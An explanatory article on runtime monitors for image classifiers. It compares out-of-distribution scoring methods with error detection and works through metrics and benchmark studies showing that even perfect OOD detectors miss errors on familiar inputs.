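# Classifier errors that out-of-distribution monitors miss under dataset shift

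## What a monitor does and how its misses are counted

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, called training data, and its accuracy usually falls under dataset shift, when the inputs it receives in use differ from those examples. A runtime monitor is a separate component that accepts or rejects each of the classifier's predictions while the system is running. Many monitors rely on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection: they reject inputs that look unlike the training data, on the assumption that the classifier will get those inputs wrong. This assumption is only partly right, and the monitor still accepts some wrong predictions, which are called its undetected errors.

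Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, simulated a road-sign reader with a neural network trained on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The classifier receives one image at a time and assigns it a class. The monitor then inspects the image, the network's internal values or its output. If the monitor raises an alarm, it cancels the classification. Otherwise, the classification goes to whatever system depends on it, which in a real car might be the speed control.

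Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box* that a neural network classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A traffic-sign classifier shown a pizza box will still name a traffic sign. The monitor adds an output that the classifier lacks, "do not know".

### Familiar inputs and three kinds of shift

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data. In experiments, these inputs come from the ordinary test set, whose images were collected with the training images but held back from training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or condition. Nobody can say exactly how much snow on a lens makes a photograph "different", so researchers choose or construct their OOD test sets by hand. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, sort those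 test sets into novelty, covariate shift and adversarial attack.

Novelty means that an input's true class is not one the classifier can predict, as with a Belgian sign that has no counterpart among the 43 German classes. Every prediction on such an input is therefore wrong.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known classes still apply. A stop sign in heavy snow is still a stop sign, and the classifier may well label it correctly. Other examples are blur, glare, a new camera and, for a medical classifier, another hospital's scanner.

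An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the classifier fail, often with changes too small for a person to notice. For example, an altered photograph of a stop sign may still look like a stop sign, but the classifier labels it as a speed limit sign.

Terms vary across the literature. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call novelty "semantic shift" and classify adversarial examples as covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues treat adversarial examples separately because they involve malicious intent. Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data in some way (an unknown road sign), from far-OOD inputs, which do not (the pizza box).

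### How the common scores work

Nearly every monitor computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats x as out-of-distribution if s(x) ≥ λ, and as in-distribution otherwise. Some scores are higher for familiar inputs, in which case the inequality is reversed. Designers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts a high share of in-distribution inputs, typically 95%.

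The scores differ in which part of the network they draw on. A neural-network classifier passes an input through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, h(x). The last layer combines these into one number per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

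pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a baseline that rejects an input when this score is low. The paper also describes a weakness of the score, which is that the exponential function grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty in the probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

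Softmax also throws something away. It depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) give exactly the same probabilities, with 99.7% for the first class in both cases. The overall size of the logits has vanished. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it, the energy:

E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

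The two sets of logits above have energies of about −8.0 and −4.0. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so a monitor rejects inputs whose energy is too high. Liu and colleagues compare two real images, using a classifier that knew ten classes of everyday objects and animals. A familiar image and a photographed house number received top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close for any sensible threshold to separate, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

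The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For familiar inputs, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding them cancels part of the signal needed for monitoring. Energy also has a flaw, because a trained classifier may give some classes systematically larger logits whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) still uses energy as one component, but first subtracts each class's average logit.

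Other scores go one layer back, to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μₖ of the training inputs in each class k, together with one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which records how widely each feature varies around those averages and how the features vary together. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class centre:

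M(x) = maxₖ [ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ) ]

Unlike ordinary distance, this distance uses the matrix S⁻¹ to measure each deviation against the usual spread. Suppose one feature has a variance of 1, another has a variance of 100, and the two vary independently. A deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. If M(x) is very negative, the input is far from every class and the monitor rejects it. The method assumes that the classes form bell-shaped clouds of roughly the same shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that real features may not fit this assumption.

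Outside-the-Box, the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, replaces clouds with boxes. To build it, one runs the training data through the network, keeps the correctly classified inputs, and collects their values at a chosen layer, class by class. Within each class a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. For each group the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of every coordinate, and these limits form a box:

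box = [min h₁, max h₁] × [min h₂, max h₂] × …

The classifier predicts a class, and the monitor checks whether the new vector falls inside any box belonging to the predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues give an example of a toy network whose vectors have two coordinates. The training vectors of the first class span 0 to 0.04 in the first coordinate and 0.27 to 0.39 in the second, and those of the second class span 0.30 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. If the network predicts the first class, a vector of (0.02, 0.30) passes. A vector of (0.20, 0.40) lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it whatever the prediction. A vector of (0.40, 0.48) passes only if the network predicts the second class.

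This monitor never rejects an input used to build its boxes. However, a vector inside a box may not belong to the class, because the box also encloses corners that contain no training examples, and the monitor accepts an unknown sign that lands in one. The original version gives only a yes or no, but Yahiaoui and colleagues turn it into a graded score by counting the coordinates that fall outside the best-fitting box.

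ReAct, by Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, is a repair applied before scoring. They noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to drive a few features to unusually high values, and that those few can produce a confident prediction by themselves. So they clip every feature at a ceiling c:

h̄(x) = min(h(x), c)

With c = 1, clipping changes the features (0.4, 0.7, 6.2) to (0.4, 0.7, 1.0). The last layer then computes new logits from the clipped features, and the monitor computes the softmax or energy score from those logits. Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of the feature values on familiar data lie below it, so clipping leaves the features of familiar inputs largely unchanged.

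### Unfamiliar, or wrong?

None of these formulas directly measures whether an input came from outside the training distribution, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A feature distance measures how far an input's features are from the training features. A softmax or energy score, in their account, measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its training labels applies. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two, but nothing in its training requires it to learn what airplanes look like. If an airplane happens to share one of those features, the classifier may label it confidently and the monitor may miss it.

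The same formulas also don't directly measure whether a prediction is wrong. A monitor can therefore be graded separately on how well it detects unfamiliar inputs and how well it detects wrong predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one score, the maximum softmax probability, on both tasks, using images, text and speech. For errors, they divided a classifier's test-set predictions into right and wrong ones and checked whether the score was higher for the right ones. For unfamiliar inputs, they compared scores on the test set with scores on noise or on material from other datasets.

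Work on the unfamiliarity question then grew into a separate field. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and most of the field came to focus on new classes. Research on the error question continued under other names, such as failure prediction. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that most work still treats the two questions as independent problems. They propose giving a system a separate score and threshold for each question, and accepting a prediction only if it passes both.

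The two questions would not matter much if they had the same answer. For the sign reader they can come apart in two of four cases:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear stop sign, read as "stop". A perfect OOD monitor accepts it, and so does a perfect error monitor. | An ordinary photograph of an 80 sign, read as 60. A perfect OOD monitor accepts it; a perfect error monitor rejects it. |
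| **Unfamiliar input** | A stop sign in snow, read as "stop". A perfect OOD monitor rejects it; a perfect error monitor accepts it. | A Belgian sign outside the 43 classes, read as "no entry". Both monitors reject it. |

The misread 80 sign is the dangerous error. The photograph looks ordinary, so a monitor that checks for unusual inputs lets the wrong speed limit through. With the snowy stop sign, the system discards a correct reading, which reduces its availability. This second error cannot occur when the input belongs to a new class, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it does not have.

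For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues score the monitor separately on two tasks, detecting OOD data and preventing failures. If the monitor raises an alarm on the misread 80 sign, they count a false positive for the first task and a true positive for the second.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged on how well it detects the classifier's errors, rather than how well it detects OOD inputs. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where the model's scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. Retraining the network changes its scope, but the set of OOD inputs stays the same. However, Yang and colleagues observe that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, people may want predictions only on inputs just like the training data, and would rather lose a few correct answers than trust the model outside the conditions it learned in. That policy is reasonable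 for unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't address errors on familiar ones.

### The counts on 1,000 inputs

An invented example shows how far the two grades can drift apart. Suppose the sign reader meets 1,000 images, 900 of them familiar and 100 taken in snow. It misreads 80 of the familiar images and 40 of the snowy ones, which makes 120 errors. A monitor then rejects 135 images, as follows:

| Images | Total | Rejected | Accepted |
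|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar, read correctly | 820 | 35 | 785 |
| Familiar, misread | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Snowy, read correctly | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Snowy, misread | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

Recall is the share of the inputs a monitor should reject that it does reject. Precision is the share of its rejections that are justified. The false alarm rate is the share of the inputs it should accept that it rejects. All three depend on what the monitor is supposed to catch.

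| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| OOD recall: share of OOD inputs rejected | (52 + 38) / 100 | 90% |
| Error recall: share of wrong predictions rejected | (10 + 38) / 120 | 40% |
| Error precision: share of rejections that were wrong predictions | 48 / 135 | 36% |
| False alarm rate, if every familiar input should pass | (35 + 10) / 900 | 5% |
| False alarm rate, if every correct prediction should pass | (35 + 52) / 880 | 10% |

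As an OOD detector this monitor looks good. It catches nine snowy images in ten and bothers only one familiar image in twenty. But 72 of the 120 errors get through, and 70 of those 72 are on familiar images. (Some studies report the same facts as coverage, the 86.5% of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the 8.3% error rate among them.)

A perfect OOD detector would reject all 100 snowy images and nothing else, so it would catch 40 of the 120 errors, or 33%. The imperfect monitor catches more errors because ten of its false alarms on familiar images happen to be on signs the classifier misread.

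Error recall also depends heavily on the mixture of inputs in the test, and a figure for it means little without that mixture. If half of the 1,000 images are snowy instead of a tenth, and the classifier, the monitor and the rates in every row stay the same, error recall rises from 40% to 80%, because most of the errors are now on snowy images, where the monitor is strong. If there are again 100 unfamiliar images, but all of them are signs of unknown classes and the monitor still rejects 90, then all 100 predictions on them are wrong. The monitor now catches 100 of 180 errors, an error recall of 56%.

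All of these measures need a threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The table above records only decisions, but we can still compute an AUROC from it by scoring "reject" as 1 and "accept" as 0 and counting a tie as half a win. A random snowy image then outranks a random familiar one 92.5% of the time, but a random misread image outranks a random correctly read one only 65% of the time. So the AUROC, like the other measures, has to be reported along with which images count as positive, the snowy ones or the misread ones.

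A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work well in service. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the measure is not ideal when one kind of case is far more common than the other, and correct predictions usually far outnumber errors.

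"False positive" means different things in different papers. Dang and colleagues treat an unsafe prediction as the positive case, so their false positive is a needless alarm. Liu and colleagues, like much of the OOD literature, treat the familiar input as positive. Their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", often shortened to FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. The monitor in the table accepts 95% of familiar images and 10 of the 100 snowy ones, so its FPR95 is 10%. Those ten snowy images raised no alarm, so FPR95 is not a false alarm rate.

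## A perfect out-of-distribution detector tested against classifier errors

The monitor in the invented example rejected 90% of the snowy images but only 40% of the errors. Guérin and colleagues tested whether a better OOD detector would close this kind of gap. They used a perfect detector, one that always correctly identifies whether an image came from the ordinary test set or from somewhere else, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it missed.

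### Two ideal monitors

Their definitions start from a classifier f and an "oracle" Ω, a function that gives the true class Ω(x) of every input x. In this notation, the classifier's scope is:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. Nobody can build one, because it would need an oracle that gives the true class of every input, and that oracle would make the classifier unnecessary. But researchers know the true class of every image in a labelled test set, so they can work out which images the ideal monitor would accept and compare a real monitor's decisions against that.

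The ideal OOD detector uses a different set, D_ID, which contains all inputs from the training distribution. It accepts the inputs in D_ID and rejects the rest, whichever classifier it is monitoring.

The choice between these definitions affects how researchers evaluate a monitor but need not affect how they build one, since the same softmax, energy and distance scores work for both. Guérin and colleagues see OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, which people adopted because they assumed that a network's knowledge matches the contents of its training data. A stand-in is useful when the real quantity is hard to measure, but they point out that classifier errors are easy to measure here, since the usual benchmarks have labels and anyone can run the classifier on them.

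### Where the training distribution ends

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say where D_ID ends. Their example uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. Their network classified 93.7% of the test images correctly. When they brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear which of these brightened sets should count as out-of-distribution, because even at a factor of 2 the images look different, but the network still classifies most of them correctly.

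Attacks raise the same difficulty. If someone changes a few random pixels and the classifier makes a few extra errors, it is debatable whether that was an attack. Novelty is clearer, since a dinosaur is not one of the ten classes, but it can still be hard to judge when an image is badly degraded. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their brightest images still shows a dog.

They even doubt that ordinary test images are in-distribution, citing a 2021 paper by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun. It found that new images almost never lie in the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On this view, only the training images themselves are certain to be in-distribution. This argument seems weaker than the one from brightness, because D_ID requires a common source, and two sets of images can share one even if neither lies inside the other's hull.

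Human judgment doesn't settle which images are OOD either. One research group had two annotators label images independently and kept those that both called OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a network, and that requiring agreement removes the doubtful images that would make the test hard.

They offer one definition that they consider unambiguous: a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level that the user has fixed. With a level of 75%, for example, the images brightened by a factor of 2 are in-distribution and those brightened by a factor of 3 are OOD. However, this definition applies only to a whole set of images. It might help an operator notice that performance has dropped over the past week, but a monitor can't use it to decide whether to accept the next image.

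The error-based target is also ambiguous for some images, although Guérin and colleagues call it unambiguous. It depends on the oracle, and if nobody can tell whether a washed-out photograph still shows a dog, it is unclear whether "dog" is an error. Keeping the original label is also a choice. But this ambiguity affects only images that are close to unreadable, whereas the ambiguity about D_ID begins with the first small change in brightness.

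### Counting the errors that pass

For familiar data, the experiment used CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with a hundred classes, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Guérin and colleagues paired each of these with nine OOD sets:

- Three sets came from other image collections with no classes in common, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.
- Three were altered versions of the familiar test images, which the researchers brightened by a factor of 3, blurred or pixelated.
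- Three came from standard attack programs (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD) run with their default settings.

That makes 27 pairs. They ran each with two network designs, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for 54 scenarios in all.

The perfect detector needed no training because the researchers already knew which set each image came from. They rejected every image from the OOD set and accepted every image from the ordinary test set, so the detector had 100% recall and precision for OOD detection. They then ran the classifier and computed the detector's recall and precision again, with the classifier's errors as the target.

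Across 18 novelty scenarios, the median error recall was below 93%. In at least half of them, the detector therefore missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, even though it correctly identified every image as in- or out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues report that recall was even lower under covariate shift and attack, but they show those results in a box plot without giving medians.

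Error precision was always 100% under novelty, because every prediction on an unknown class is wrong. It dropped considerably under the other shifts, where the detector rejected many correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

### Why a perfect detector misses errors

A short calculation accounts for this pattern. Guérin and colleagues do not give it, but it follows from their definitions. Let p be the share of OOD inputs in the test, e_out the classifier's error rate on those inputs, and e_in its error rate on familiar ones. The perfect detector catches all the errors on OOD inputs, which make up p·e_out of the whole test, and misses all the errors on familiar inputs, which make up (1 − p)·e_in. Therefore:

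error recall = p·e_out / (p·e_out + (1 − p)·e_in)

error precision = e_out

Under novelty, e_out is 1. If the classifier gets 7% of familiar inputs wrong and half of the test inputs belong to new classes, error recall is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.035), or 93%, which is about what the experiment found. On a harder task, where the classifier gets 27% of familiar inputs wrong, recall falls to 79%. The detector misses only the classifier's errors on familiar inputs, which OOD detectors are not meant to catch.

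As with the sign reader, the result depends strongly on the mixture of inputs, here p. For the classifier with a 7% error rate, if 5,000 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, the detector catches 5,000 errors and misses 350. If only 100 belong to new classes, the same detector and classifier give 100 caught errors and 693 missed ones, an error recall of 13%.

The brightness figures support the same conclusion for covariate shift. The table below applies the formulas to that network, whose error rate on the unaltered images was 6.3%, and adds a row for new classes.

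| OOD inputs | Classifier's accuracy on them | Error precision | Error recall if half of inputs are OOD | Error recall if 10% are OOD | Error recall if 1% are OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness × 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% | 26% | 3% |
| Brightness × 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% | 44% | 7% |
| Brightness × 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% | 52% | 9% |
| New classes | 0% | 100% | 94% | 64% | 14% |

Error recall rises as the classifier gets worse on OOD images, because the detector catches all the additional errors. The detector still misses 63 errors in every 1,000 familiar images in every row, so the higher recall does not mean the system is safer. Recall is highest for new classes, where the classifier gets every image wrong and e_out reaches its maximum of 1. For a given classifier and mixture of inputs, a perfect OOD detector therefore cannot have higher error recall on covariate shift or attacks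 than on new classes, which fits the order that Guérin and colleagues found.

The finding that a perfect detector misses "more than 7%" of errors therefore depends as much on the test as on the detector. Testing a classifier once on each original image and once on an altered copy sets p to 50%. Unknown signs would presumably be much rarer for a road-sign classifier in ordinary traffic, so a perfect detector could miss far more than 7% of its errors. In a snowstorm, p might be close to 100%, and a perfect detector would catch almost every error but reject nearly every input.

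With a perfect detector, the error rate among accepted inputs, or selective risk, does not depend on the mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. The detector removes every OOD input, and the classifier gets a fraction e_in of the remaining inputs wrong. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the selective risk is 7% whether 100 or 5,000 of them belong to new classes. A perfect OOD detector therefore restores the classifier's ordinary test-set accuracy but can't improve on it.

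### Six real monitors

Guérin and colleagues next asked whether OOD tests at least identify the best monitor for catching errors. They compared six monitors: Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, maximum softmax probability, energy, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. Five of these need a threshold, and the researchers chose the one that maximized each monitor's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labels that are unavailable in deployment, so the test conditions favored these five monitors.

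A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared each pair of monitors twice, once with OOD inputs as the target and once with classifier errors. The test takes the difference between the two monitors in each of the 54 scenarios, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for the scenarios where each monitor did better. If neither monitor is better overall, the two totals should be similar.

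The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the target was errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for errors. Someone who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore easily choose the wrong one. Some caution is needed with the p-values because the 54 scenarios share three datasets and two network designs, so they are far from independent. But the claim that the ranking depends on the target doesn't rest on any single p-value, and separate evidence on larger images supports it.

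That evidence comes from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*. They worked with classifiers for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection, and assembled 31,807 images from 637 other classes. They took these from the same parent collection, so that the new images would differ in class but as little as possible in style. They then compared maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit and averaged the AUROC over 13 networks:

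| Score | Detecting new classes | Detecting errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 86.9% |

The maximum logit does slightly better than the other score on new classes but worse on errors, even though images from new classes count as cases to reject in both columns. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the reversal to the familiar images that the classifiers had misread. Both scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked the misread familiar images as more trustworthy. This improves its result on an OOD test, where familiar images are supposed to pass, but worsens it on an error test, where misread images should be rejected.

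The two studies' results differ for ReAct, however. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured an AUROC of 65.7% for ReAct on the same images when the target was classifier errors, far below that of the softmax score. Guérin and colleagues used smaller images and different networks, and compared monitors at a chosen threshold. Evidently, the ranking of monitors can still vary between settings when the target is errors.

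### Leaving the classifier's mistakes out of the monitor

The error-based view also suggests that a monitor should learn what is normal only from the training images that the classifier gets right. Most monitors learn it from all the training data, but a network usually misclassifies some of those images. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor meant to catch errors should treat those 127 as examples of what to reject.

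A few such images can affect Outside-the-Box a lot, since the single most extreme value sets each side of a box. In the earlier toy network, the box for the first class ran from 0 to 0.04 in one coordinate and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the other. If the network misread one training image of that class and gave it the vector (0.35, 0.45), a box that included it would run from 0 to 0.35 and from 0.27 to 0.45. It would then accept the vector (0.20, 0.40), which was outside the original box.

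Guérin and colleagues tested this with a simplified Outside-the-Box that did no clustering, and averaged the results over the 54 scenarios:

| Images used to build the boxes | Mean error recall | Mean error precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| All training images | 75% | 68% |
| Only correctly classified images | 77% | 68% |

The gain in recall is small but consistent (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Precision fell by too little to show in the rounded averages. Henzinger and colleagues had already left out misclassified images when they designed the monitor, so the experiment mainly confirms their choice.

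On average across scenarios, the working monitor missed 23% of errors even with the cleaner boxes, and 32% of its rejections were of correct predictions. The standard deviation of recall was 18 percentage points, so the monitor missed many more errors in some scenarios.

### New classes as a separate job

One reply to Guérin and colleagues is that researchers designed OOD detection to find new classes, which is worth doing for its own sake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that a system that keeps learning needs to detect unknown kinds of object so that people can collect examples of them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) similarly distinguishes detecting unknown categories, such as a bicycle that the system has never learned about, from detecting familiar categories in new conditions, such as driving at night, when performance may get worse. If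 an error monitor outputs only "reject", the operator cannot tell which of these has happened, or whether the classifier got an ordinary image wrong.

This is a good reason to keep detectors for new classes, but it does not make them sufficient as safety monitors. Such a detector could be paired with a separate error detector for familiar inputs, which would catch most of the detected errors when new classes are rare. In the example with 100 new-class inputs among 10,000, an error detector that caught half of the 693 familiar errors would raise overall error recall from 13% to 56%. Evaluators would still have to count classifier errors to measure this gain.

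A better defence of OOD detection is that it keeps the error rate among accepted inputs predictable. Designers measure this rate, e_in, before release and can plan for it, but they cannot plan for the error rate in conditions they never tested. A perfect OOD detector would reject inputs from those conditions, so the system would go on making errors at the measured rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach. It starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, and uses OOD detection to identify when the system has left it. It treats errors that come from the model's structure or training as a separate region.

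This defence succeeds if the system can tolerate wrong predictions at e_in, the error rate seen in testing. If a 7% error rate is already too dangerous, no OOD detector can make the system safe, and the designers need a more accurate classifier or a monitor that catches errors on familiar inputs.

### Accept or reject a changed image

Researchers disagree more about whether a detector should flag covariate shift than about whether it should flag new classes, because the classifier may still be right about shifted inputs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should cope with changed conditions, and that benchmarks which treat changed images as OOD contradict this goal. Under this proposal, a detector should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that some changes make the task itself ill-posed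 even when the classes stay the same, and that the system should then discard the prediction as unreliable.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that neither policy can be right for every classifier. Accepting all changed images makes sense if the classifier classifies them all correctly, and rejecting them all makes sense if it gets none right. They measured the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers, a standard ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP, on four sets of changed images. CLIP learned from a large and varied collection of images and text.

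| Changed images | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| New photographs collected a decade later | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Other styles and domains | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier confidently misread them | 0.0% | 22.8% |

The standard network classified 72.4% of the images in the first row correctly, and rejecting every image in that row would discard those predictions. Rejecting every image in the last row would discard no correct predictions from the standard network, but it would discard some from CLIP. Averly and Chao therefore redefine OOD so that an input is OOD for a given model if that model misclassifies it.

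They keep the name "OOD detection" but concede the main point of the complaint. Their target gives the same decisions as the ideal monitor of Guérin and colleagues, since both accept an input only if f(x) equals the true class. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts the same target under the name "failure detection". In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal warn that using one term for both targets may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

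Averly and Chao do address the problem of the test mixture by reporting results separately for misclassified familiar images, misclassified changed images and images from new classes. Anyone who knows how often each group will occur in their own setting can then calculate an overall error recall for it, which they couldn't do from a single combined figure.

They also found that the more accurate a classifier was on changed images, the better a monitor could generally separate its right answers on those images from its wrong ones. This suggests that making classifiers more robust both reduces errors and makes the remaining ones easier to catch.

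The error-based target still gives a strange result on badly degraded images. If a ten-class classifier performs at chance on these images, about one in ten of its predictions will be correct, and rejecting any of those counts as a false alarm. A safety engineer would want to reject all of these images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* seems right to argue here that a prediction can be too unreliable to use even when it happens to be correct. This matters much less for the images brightened by a factor of 2, where 80.4% accuracy is clearly not luck.

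### Why no such perfect detector exists

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect OOD detection because they could not build it. Li and colleagues argued that the usual scores do not measure where an input came from, and their experiments show how far real detectors fall short. In one, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In tests of 14 ImageNet networks, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

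To test whether better scores could fix this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector never sees labelled OOD images. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this gap irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, since a non-linear method might extract more from the same features.

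Li and colleagues make the opposite complaint to Guérin and colleagues. They want OOD detectors to detect OOD inputs, and object that softmax scores respond to uncertainty about the label instead. For example, classifiers are less certain about familiar ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, and softmax scores barely separate these from images of new classes (an AUROC of about 60%). This sensitivity to label uncertainty is a fault in an OOD detector but useful in a monitor meant to catch errors, although a photograph with several objects may have more than one acceptable label.

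The choice of target can also change the classifier itself. In outlier exposure, engineers add images from other sources during training and train the network to assign equal probability to every class for those images. Li and colleagues found that this improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on familiar images and cut its accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%.

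Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Perfect versions of these methods would make the same decisions as the detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated, so they would still accept every error on a familiar input.

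## Three working monitors on 79 altered datasets

In October 2021, a year before the study of the perfect detector, Ferreira and colleagues reported tests of three working monitors on 79 datasets. This was an early attempt to measure both how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor catches and how many errors it prevents. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than guessing at random. Monitors score better in later benchmarks with stronger networks, but they still miss many unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes.

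### Altered images as injected faults

The design comes from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to test whether its protective equipment responds. Here the faults are unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues altered ordinary test images, or added images of other classes, then ran the classifier with a monitor attached and recorded what each did. Because they had introduced the faults themselves, they knew which images were unfamiliar and could check the monitor's alarms against them.

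Their datasets covered five kinds of OOD data:

- class novelty, such as signs that the classifier had never learned
- noise, meaning random disturbance of the pixels
- anomalies, meaning defects in the picture itself
- distributional shifts, such as rotated images
- adversarial attacks

Noise, anomalies and distributional shifts are all covariate shift in the terms used so far. The classifier was a LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s for handwritten digits. Its tasks included the German road signs and CIFAR-10.

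Each monitor checks a different stage of the classifier's processing. ALOOC, an adversarially learned one-class classifier, checks the input image. It consists of two networks trained against each other on ordinary images only. The first learns to restore original images from noisy copies, and the second learns to tell restored images from real ones. After training, the first network should restore familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor rejects an image if the second network gives its restored version a low score. ALOOC uses no information from the classifier, so it raises the same alarms whichever classifier it protects, even if that classifier would have handled the image correctly.

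Outside-the-Box, the monitor that stores boxes around training activations, examines the network's inner layers.

ODIN works on the outputs. Liang, Li and Srikant introduced it in 2018 as an improvement on the maximum softmax probability, and it makes two changes to that score. The first is to divide the logits by a "temperature" T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ e^(zₖ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … )

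A high temperature T partly spreads out top probabilities that are crowded near 100%. At T = 1, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (14, 2, 1) give top probabilities of 99.7% and almost exactly 100%, which are hard to separate. At T = 10, they give 49% and 64%.

The second change is to shift every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the score. This nudge is meant to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. The monitor computes S again for the shifted image x̃ and rejects the original if the new score is below the threshold.

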